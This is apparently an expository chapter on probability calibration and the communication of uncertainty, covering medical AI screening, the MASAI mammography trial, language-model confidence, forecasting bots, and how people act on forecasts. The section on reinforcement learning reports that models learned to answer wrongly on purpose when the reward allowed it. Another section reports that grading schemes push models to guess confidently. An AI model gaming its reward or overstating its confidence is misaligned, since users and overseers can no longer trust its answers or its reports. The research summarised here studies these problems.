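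In the terms of Chow's rule, the designers had treated declining to grade an image as carrying no penalty, although the patient lost a day's work and took up an appointment with a scarce specialist. Beede (2020) reports in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then had eye specialists review the ungradable images together with the patients' records and refer only the patients who needed it. The software declined as often as before, but each refusal now took a few minutes of a specialist's time instead of requiring the patient to travel.

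*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites as a deep-learning system screened them. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while regional specialists caught 84.8% at about the same rate of false alarms. In all, 31.5% of patients were referred for signs of disease, poor vision or unreadable images. The specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study is evidence that the system is accurate, but not that it reduces their workload.

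How often a system declines to give a result is partly a design choice. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports results for two other products on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the images of 438 patients, and another 133 lacked the photographs it required, so it returned results for only two thirds. RetCAD scored all 1,618 patients who had any photograph, but recommended excluding at least one eye for 120 of them because of poor image quality. With RetCAD, the clinic therefore decides whether to use a doubtful result.

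A system can also reject too few images. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* reports that human graders at an Indian public clinic judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, 21 of which had cataracts. The AI system rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract. The system also detected 26.5% of cases of diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Poor image quality may not explain the missed cases, but rejecting the photographs would have given the patients with cataracts a reason to see a doctor.

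All these systems decline to diagnose when the image is poor, even if the eye is healthy, but not when a sharp image shows a borderline case. The evidence therefore shows little about whether the systems can detect when their diagnoses are likely to be wrong.

### The MASAI mammography trial

In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this procedure or to one in which an AI system, Transpara, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read scans with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. Transpara also marked suspicious areas on scans with a score of 8 or higher.

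Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, reported on the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Scans | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 72.3 |

The system failed to score the remaining 306 scans, which went through the standard procedure. Overall, 92% of scans had a single reader, and 36 of the 244 cancers were in those scans.

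The software's makers had set the scale to put about a tenth of scans at each level, so a score of 10 is a rank, not a probability of cancer. In the trial, only 7% of scans scored 10. The software ranked scans nearly as well in real use as it had in studies on stored scans. It gave the top score to 85% of the cancers found at screening in the trial, compared with 87% to 90% in those studies.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* that, over the whole trial, radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, with almost the same rate of false alarms. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the control group.

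Some of the extra cancers found at screening could be harmless, so the trial's main measure was the number of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The difference could be chance, since the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the result just meets their standard. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without.

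MASAI is the strongest evidence in medicine that a machine's score can direct human attention safely, but it can't show how much each part of the intervention contributed. Radiologists in the AI group had their workload rearranged and also saw the risk scores and the marks on the images. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to make radiologists more cautious about recalling women with low scores and more alert when scores were high. All the radiologists also worked at one Swedish centre, and most were experienced.

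Results from other programmes are similar but less certain, because those programmes did not randomise women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about as many women. With AI, Denmark's programme found more cancers, had fewer false alarms and cut reading by a third. A 2026 review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, does not average such workload savings, because each programme's saving depends on the score it chooses as the threshold for a second reader.

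### Clearing scans without a human reader

In MASAI a radiologist read every scan, so the AI never cleared a woman on its own. By a rough estimate from the trial's figures, a system that cleared every scan scored 1 to 7 would spare radiologists 76% of all scans and miss the six cancers found in that group, 2.5% of those detected. It would also miss any cancers in the group that the single reader missed, and finding those would require follow-up results broken down by score.

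A rank alone isn't enough to decide whether that is acceptable. Radiologists read about 5,000 of these scans for each cancer they found. Reading them is worthwhile if the harm of finding one cancer late outweighs the work of 5,000 readings, and a country with few radiologists may reasonably decide differently from Sweden. Either country would have to recheck the figure for its own population and after every software update, because a score of 7 could then mean a different risk.

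## How well large language models know when they are right

A large language model can write a wrong drug dose as fluently as a right one, so users need something other than fluency to judge which answers to trust. A sepsis model is designed to produce a risk score, but a language model produces text, so someone has to decide what counts as its confidence.

### Three ways to get a confidence

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the product is 0.72. The product shrinks as an answer gets longer, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which here is 0.85.

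The probability a language model assigns to its answer measures how likely the wording is, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model might divide its probability between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" even though both give the same answer. Companies that sell access to their models also often withhold the token probabilities.

Anyone can instead ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. But the model generates that number as text, just as it generates its answer, and the number varies with the wording of the request. As ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*, it may partly reflect how the model follows instructions rather than how uncertain it is.

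The remaining method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven answers in ten mean the same thing, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as asking once, and it can't expose a consistent error, because a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in all ten answers.

In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated percentages are not, or the reverse. A calibration result therefore applies only to the kind of confidence the researchers measured.

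### From the early findings to current models

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could give calibrated confidence when asked in a suitable way. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary, models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards, even when their accuracy improves.

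The training objectives probably explain this. A text predictor learns by minimising the logarithmic score of the next token, which is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest probabilities. Post-training on human ratings rewards answers that people like, and people may like confident ones.

The best recent models state fairly good probabilities on some tests, as the results below show, but developers seldom report calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the public reports for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they say they may have missed isolated cases.

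### Stated confidence on multiple-choice questions

For ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues wrote 200 questions with four options each and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. The questions were split equally among puzzles about physical objects, exact calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and questions about things that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Fifteen models answered every question three times, each time giving the percentage chance that their answer was right.

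Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and the one human tester scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, would have done better by stating 50% every time, which scores 0.25.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 was. With both at 0.103, that contrast depends on a difference lost in rounding. The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy and ranking, and the "best-calibrated" model was in fact underconfident on all four kinds of question. The results for weaker models are better evidence that accuracy and calibration can come apart, since several had reasonable accuracy and still scored worse than random guessing.

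The comparison with the human tester is also less favourable to the models than it looks, because Gemini matched the tester's score mostly by getting more answers right. The tester was right 70.5% of the time, and stating 70.5% for every answer would have scored 0.208. The tester halved that by being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, so stating 82.7% for every answer would have scored 0.143, and varying its percentages reduced that by little more than a quarter. The tester was a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, so this result may not hold for people in general.

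More reasoning improved GPT-5's score from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard setting, but the high setting was slightly worse than the standard one, at 0.121.

### Forecasting its own success on open conjectures

An unsolved research problem gives a model no baseline for estimating its chance of success, unlike a question with four options, where a guess is right about a quarter of the time. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that by its own estimate it had at least an even chance of settling in one or two sessions. On 12 August 2026 it gave each a probability of success. The same model family then worked on them until 1 September, with web search, computation and several copies running in parallel. Khaitan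 and colleagues accepted a solution only with a computer-checked proof.

The analysis excluded 13 problems. Eight had already been solved when the model gave its probabilities, three were not clear true-or-false questions, and two lacked a condition, which allowed a trivial answer. For the other 87, the average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions. The model solved nine, or 10.3%.

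| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and stating 10% would have scored 0.09. A mathematician who attempts a problem only if the chance of success is above 20% would attempt all 87 problems if she trusted the stated probabilities. The observed success rate was above 20% only for the nine problems rated 80% or higher.

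But the AUROC was 0.714, meaning that a solved problem had a higher stated probability than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician who could make only 17 attempts, and chose the 17 problems rated 75% or higher, would have got four solutions, compared with an average of fewer than two from 17 problems chosen at random. She can use the ranking without trusting the stated probabilities, much as a hospital can use a risk score after recalibrating it.

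That conclusion rests on only nine successes. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval for the AUROC is roughly 0.52 to 0.91, so the ranking might be barely better than chance. The real uncertainty is larger, because some problems were linked and were solved by the same argument.

Khaitan and colleagues found that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction of a problem for a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

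The gap is probably wider because the model chose problems that it rated at least 50%. If its ratings contain random error, such a list will include many problems that it overrated, as in the optimizer's curse. The study therefore shows how far to trust the model's high ratings, but not whether the model would also overrate a conjecture that someone else picked.

Models have improved since. Anthropic released a new version of its strongest model in November 2026 and reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the model solved two open problems in black hole physics during testing. A stronger model could bring its success rate closer to its stated 61.7% by solving more problems, without getting better at judging which ones it can solve.

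### Agents and the newest system cards

Something similar may be happening with *agents*, models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports tests of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service tasks such as refunds and booking changes. After each task, the agent rated its confidence that it had succeeded.

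Calibration was noticeably better in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to give successes higher confidence than failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated as its success rate rises towards 90%, but a user still can't tell which tasks it failed. This could explain the pattern on GAIA, but the study doesn't show that it does.

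Errors in a benchmark can also make a model look overconfident. Earlier work had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so the study used only the other 26. Calibration looked clearly worse on the full set, because an agent that confidently solves a task is marked wrong if the answer key is wrong. With only 26 tasks, though, a few unlucky failures can change a model's measured discrimination a lot.

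According to the *system card*, the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 when it had no access to sources. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the extra answers were right slightly less than half the time. They would lower the score much more if each wrong answer lost nine points instead of one.

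The card for Mythos 5.2, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), describes an exercise where expert teams used the model for biological research. It concludes that the model was "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" and tended to overrate minor variations on existing work. This conclusion concerns the quality of the model's advice and does not compare stated probabilities with observed frequencies. As in the conjecture study, the model overrated ideas that it had helped to produce.

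### Grading that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers optimise their models for such tests and so produce models that score well but guess when uncertain.

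Their explanation starts with training, before any test. If nothing in the data lets a model tell true statements about an obscure matter from false ones, ordinary statistical pressure will lead it to produce some false ones. Grading then gives developers little reason to have the model abstain instead.

They propose changing how existing benchmarks score uncertain answers. In the version that Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, each question comes with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is 3 points for a threshold of 75%. This is Chow's rule with the threshold stated in advance.

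Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Usual score | Score with a 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 70 | 30 | 0 | 70 | −20 |
| Declines when unsure | 65 | 5 | 30 | 65 | 50 |

The test has to state the threshold because a model can't otherwise determine how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues want these changes made to the benchmarks that already dominate leaderboards. They expect additional hallucination tests to help less, since developers would still compete on the existing benchmarks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense would keep the existing scores and add a calibration score next to each, and they consider the two proposals compatible.

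The argument shows convincingly what the usual grading rewards. It does not show how much hallucination would fall if the grading changed, because a model also needs usable estimates of its own confidence to respond to a threshold.

### Rewarding honest confidence in training

Developers can build the scoring rule into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the model states its confidence in each answer and its reward is the negative of its Brier score, it does best for any given answer by reporting its true confidence. But it can earn more by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right, reported at 70% confidence, earns −0.21 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero earns 0, the highest reward possible.

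Adding one point for a right answer fixes this. The average reward for an honest report is then *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², so a better answer always earns more. But if developers double the weight on the Brier penalty, an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success earns an average of 0.3 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12, and a deliberate error again scores higher, at 0. Tan and colleagues prove that this reward is safe only if the weight is at most 1. In their experiments, models learned to answer some questions wrongly on purpose when the reward allowed it, while the safe rewards discouraged this.

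They also show how such rewards relate to the penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Instead of setting one threshold, a developer can average the score over all thresholds, counting the model as having answered whenever its stated confidence *c* is above the threshold. If the weight on threshold *t* is 2(1 − *t*), a right answer earns 1 − (1 − *c*)² and a wrong one loses *c*². These scores equal the Brier reward with the extra point for being right.

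Other weights bias a model towards too much or too little confidence. One of the rewards Tan and colleagues tested gives *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, compared with 0.98 under the Brier reward. Models trained with this reward tended to be less confident than those trained with the Brier reward, which is usually the safer bias when errors are serious.

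Confidence learned on one kind of question may not carry over to another, as happened with the trained judge of trivia answers described earlier.

### Prompts that reward abstention

Users who can't retrain a model can still change its instructions. *I-CALM*, a method from Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), asks the model how confident it is and tells it that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. It also lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and aren't used to train the model.

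Zong and colleagues tested this on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. When the model declined to answer, they made it guess, which showed whether the answer it had withheld was right. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the average score under the payoffs stated in the prompt.

| Method | Answer rate | Wrong among answered | Points per question |
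|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | −0.05 |
| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 0.45 |
| Cut-off on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 0.37 |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 0.34 |

The I-CALM prompt greatly reduced the share of wrong answers, but an ordinary cut-off on stated confidence did slightly better at the same answer rate. The prompt made the model more cautious, but the model still did not follow the rule set by the announced payoffs, which make answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 70%. Its answers were right 64.5% of the time, so it would have earned more, 0.40, by declining every question.

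The model scored the most points when it was simply allowed to say "I don't know", but it then withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right, compared with about a fifth under I-CALM. With the same permission, a small Llama model answered only 0.2% of questions. On that model and on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, I-CALM did better than applying the cut-off to stated confidence. For GPT-5 mini, I-CALM's advantage was in calibration, with an expected calibration error of 0.104 compared with 0.172.

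### Models that give a probability for every option

Some developers now train *decision models*, which output a probability for each possible answer instead of one answer with a confidence. If the reward is the probability the model gave to one person's choice, the model does best by putting all the probability on the most common answer, just as an absolute-error penalty pushes forecasters towards certainty. With a logarithmic score, it does best by reporting its actual estimate of each probability.

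Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compared such rewards on data about people's opinions and judgments in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*. The table shows how far the predicted distributions were from the real ones, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. All rows except the first use the same small model, Qwen3.5-2B.

| Model and training | Opinion survey | Safety of conversations | Safety of conversations, worst-fitted group |
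|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, a released decision model | 0.118 | 0.096 | 0.202 |
| No extra training | 0.066 | 0.046 | 0.132 |
| Reward for matching one person's choice | 0.104 | 0.078 | 0.183 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.046 | 0.033 | 0.162 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 0.027 | 0.013 | 0.078 |

Training with the matching reward gave worse results than no training. Training with the logarithmic score improved the fit to the whole population, but on conversation safety it worsened the fit to the worst-served group. Jev, which is designed to produce probabilities but had no training on these data, did worse than the small general model on both datasets. Designing a model to produce probabilities evidently doesn't ensure that they are accurate on unfamiliar questions.

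Li and colleagues also argue that a calibrated probability can leave out information a user needs. Suppose a model predicts that viewers of a Van Gogh painting are equally likely to feel contentment or sadness. The forecast is calibrated whether half the viewers are sure they feel content and half are sure they feel sad, or every viewer is torn. In the first case it helps to find out which kind of viewer is looking, and in the second it helps to gather more evidence. Their method therefore has the model list the different beliefs people hold, estimate how common each is, and predict the answers for each one separately.

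### Forecasting world events

Forecasting contests test the probabilities a model gives to real-world events. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares *bots* (automated forecasters built on language models) with its professional forecasters. In spring 2026, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of them.

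In the summer round, the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 93% of the time. The gap had been much larger a year earlier:

| Round | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
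| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The tie applies only to the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so the averaging that helped the COVID-19 forecasters didn't make up for so many weak members. Picking ten bots from 274 after their results are known can also make them look better than they are, unless the organisers pick them using different questions from those in the comparison. Among individuals, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring.

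Results from other contests are similar. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, another benchmark, had a Brier score of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters. In July 2026 the organisation that runs ForecastBench announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

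Some of the evidence from ForecastBench is weaker than it seems, because forecasters can see a market's price for many of the questions. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than they would have by copying the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. This is consistent with parity between language models and superforecasters, since both may be about as good as the market. But it is unclear how well the same systems would forecast where no market exists, which is the usual situation for a hospital or a flood agency.

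Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the questions resolved so far favour machines because most are short-term and rich in data. In *Not So Fast*, it adds that some questions labelled as real-world events, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a database. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check it as the longer-range questions resolve.

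## What people do with stated uncertainty

When meteorologists estimate the value of a forecast, or medical researchers calculate a model's net benefit, they assume that users act if and only if the probability passes their threshold. Psychologists have tested how closely people follow this rule.

### Deciding when to salt a road

Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, uses a computer game about icy roads to study what people do with stated uncertainty. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014), a dissertation she supervised, reports three experiments with the game. Each player runs a company that keeps a town's roads clear for 120 winter days. Salting costs $1,000 of play money a day. Not salting costs nothing on a mild night and $6,000 if the temperature falls to freezing, so the cost-loss ratio is 17%. Good players won a few real dollars.

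In the first experiment, 304 students each saw one of four kinds of forecast. Every forecast gave an expected low temperature, such as 35°F. One group saw only the temperature, and the other three also saw either the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"), or advice from a computer that applied the 17% rule correctly. The table covers players who saw the more accurate forecasts first. Excess cost is how much more their decisions cost on average than the best possible ones given the true probabilities.

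| Forecast | Excess cost per decision | Trust in forecast (1–5) | Salted at 10–16% risk | Failed to salt at 17–23% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 30% | 51% |
| With advice | $293 | 2.21 | 22% | 51% |
| With percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 10% | 65% |
| With frequency | $205 | 2.82 | 21% | 54% |

Adding the percentage cut the excess cost by about a third, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. It also raised trust in the forecast. Players who always followed the computer's advice would have had no excess cost, so the advice group must have ignored it often.

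The results in the last column are less encouraging. Players shown percentages chose to salt more often than the others when the risk was well above the threshold, but less often when it was just above. The few who reported using a probability cut-off put it at about 31% on average, nearly twice the correct cut-off. Serious dangers usually call for action at low probabilities, where these players did worst. The benefit also depended on experience, since the four groups did about equally well when the less accurate forecasts came first.

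LeClerc then tried to make the advice more persuasive by explaining either the 17% rule or that following it would pay off in the long run. Neither explanation improved decisions or trust. In the third experiment, players who saw both the advice and a percentage did clearly better than those who saw only a temperature, but they still failed to salt on 60% of nights with a 17–23% risk, compared with 55% for the temperature-only group. LeClerc recommends combining the advice with a percentage, but no group saw the percentage alone, so the experiment can't show that the advice added anything. A forecast that gave the night's risk next to the 17% threshold would also have been useful to test.

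### Percentages, frequencies and words

How a forecaster words a probability can matter more than whether she gives it as a percentage. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* describes another experiment by Joslyn's group, in which people decided whether to issue an advisory for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when told the chance of winds above 20 knots, but far more when told the chance of winds below 20 knots, although each figure implies the other.

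Evidence is mixed on whether people understand probabilities better as percentages or as frequencies. Older research favoured frequencies, a later study by Joslyn and a colleague favoured percentages, and LeClerc found no reliable difference. People may already think of weather in terms of many similar days, in which case the choice of format would matter less for weather than for a one-off event.

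Words such as "likely" are a poor substitute for a numerical probability or a single best estimate. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 professional avalanche forecasters gave percentages for several terms, ranging from 8% to 64% for "likely" and from 28% to 90% for "very likely". AI systems also mostly express uncertainty in such words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models assign them higher probabilities than people do, so a reader may take a model's "likely" to indicate a lower chance than the model would assign it.

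Experts don't always use probabilities well either. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* cites a study of experienced airspace operators who knew that weather forecasts were uncertain but could not allow for it properly in their decisions.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Many scientists and officials fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range ("minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000") or a statement that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

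In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries early in the COVID-19 pandemic. In their text, 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table shows the change in trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the estimate alone.

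| | Range: trust in number | Range: trust in source | Vague statement: trust in number | Vague statement: trust in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four experiments combined | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.55 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.09 |

Neither effect of a range on trust in the source was statistically significant. In a second study, Kerr and colleagues showed 2,309 people in Britain a number for either current COVID-19 deaths or a forecast for the next week. In both cases, a range had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source. The vague statement again lowered trust in the number.

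van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. The article said that the rate had risen from 3.8% to 3.9%, and some readers also saw that the true figure could be between 3.7% and 4.1%. Those readers rated the figure as slightly more uncertain but trusted it no less.

These results are good evidence that being honest about uncertainty reduces trust only slightly, at least when forecasters put numbers on it, but weaker evidence that people understand the numbers. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range, participants did not perceive a significant difference in how uncertain the figure was. Readers who notice a range but not its width learn little that would help them make a decision. Adding only the word "estimated" conveyed even less uncertainty, since readers took the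 figure to be as certain as before.

Kerr and colleagues found no case in which stating uncertainty increased trust, but it did in LeClerc's game. A likely reason is that his players learned each night's temperature. A forecast of 35°F looks wrong when the roads freeze, unless it also gave a 20% chance of freezing. Readers of a news article about unemployment never learn the true figure, so they can't see that a stated range was justified.

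People also disagree in ways that average effects don't show. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, 25% to 49% of participants in one set of studies took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as the opposite.

### When one percentile is enough

The statistician Adrian Raftery worked on probabilistic forecasts for several organisations and concludes in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* that different users need different things from a forecast. Someone choosing between a sweater and a T-shirt needs only the best estimate. A health official who sees HIV infections rise needs a range, to judge whether the rise is larger than expected. A wind energy company that knows the penalty for delivering too little power can use the full distribution to minimise its expected loss. Raftery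 calls users of this last kind "decision theorists" and says he met none in the five projects he describes.

A "risk avoider", as he uses the term, wants to keep the chance of a bad outcome below some limit, and one percentile is often enough for that. The International Whaling Commission had to set a quota for Inuit hunters of bowhead whales without letting the population shrink, but the highest safe catch was uncertain. Until 1991 the commission's scientists ran their population model with high, central and low assumptions and treated the results as a rough range. They then rejected this method because nobody could say how probable the range was, and because the method could make decisions look safer than they were.

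Raftery and his colleagues calculated a full probability distribution for the safe catch. The commission took its 5th percentile as an upper limit and set the quota slightly below it. Officials largely ignored the rest of the distribution, so they had no more information to absorb than if they had been given a best estimate. Over the next ten years, the whale population grew and the hunt continued.

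The scientists had considered formally weighing the harms but thought that members would never agree on how many whales a hunting community's needs were worth. A 5% limit was easier to accept because the commission didn't have to discuss a ratio of harms, but the limit still implies one. By the quantile rule for uneven losses, the 5th percentile is the best estimate for someone who considers setting the limit too high 19 times as harmful as setting it too low by the same amount.

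Raftery's department used a similar shortcut when deciding how many graduate students to admit. With 20 offers, it was as likely to have too few students for its teaching posts as too many for its funds. The chair looked at the distributions for several numbers of offers and chose 23, which left about a one-in-three chance of having too few students. Raftery later worked out that the choice fits the view that an unfilled post is twice as bad as an unfunded student.

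A single percentile works in these cases because one body makes the decision. A public forecast has users with different limits, so Raftery's team gave the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of temperature on its weather website, along with the chances of freezing and of heavy rain. The team left a chance blank when it was below 5%. That keeps the page simple, but a user with a cost-loss ratio of 2% can't tell from a blank whether the chance is above 2%, the point at which they should act.

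### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England long published its economic forecasts as *fan charts*, in which shaded bands around a central projection show how likely other outcomes are. In April 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, completed a review of the Bank's forecasting and recommended that the charts "should be eliminated" (City AM, *Bank of England commits to ‘once in a generation’ reform*). He argued that they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and got little public attention.

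Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to give less prominence to its central forecast and to publish more scenarios. He argued that scenarios would show why the Bank had chosen a policy, what could make its forecast wrong, and whether its plans would still work if it had misjudged the economy. A band on a chart may show that inflation could reach 5%, but not whether the cause would be oil prices or wages, or what the Bank would do about it.

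Some economists already disliked the charts. Paul Dales complained that they had become so wide that they were "meaningless", according to City AM's *What is the Bank of England’s ‘once in a generation’ Bernanke review?*. Oxford Economics called them a "flawed" concept and found the Bank's reluctance to use scenarios baffling in *What the Bernanke review says about the state of forecasting*. Others were less impressed with the review. The economist Charles Goodhart headed his reply "The grass is always greener" in King's College London's collection *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's Forecast Process*.

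The Bank's growth forecasts had shown little ability to predict weak growth beyond the current quarter, so the probabilities in the charts may have been of little use. That is a better reason to drop the charts than Dales's complaint, which is a poor one. If the economy really is that hard to predict, a wide band is accurate and gives firms a reason not to plan around the centre.

The Bank of England accepted all of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke Backs BOE Scenarios, Axing Fan Charts*. Its February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) still described a central projection as a "reasonable baseline" and set scenarios beside it. In April the Bank replaced the single forecast with three scenarios because of the war in Iran (Reuters, 2026). In the mildest, inflation peaked at a little over 3.5%. By July the Bank was again publishing figures for a central projection as well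 as for scenarios, according to its *Monetary Policy Report July 2026*.

Members of the committee that sets interest rates have used the scenarios as Bernanke hoped. In May 2026 one of them, Swati Dhingra, said that policy looked tight enough to avoid a rate rise if the moderate scenario occurred (investingLive, 2026). A business can learn from such a statement how the Bank might react, which it could not learn from a fan chart.

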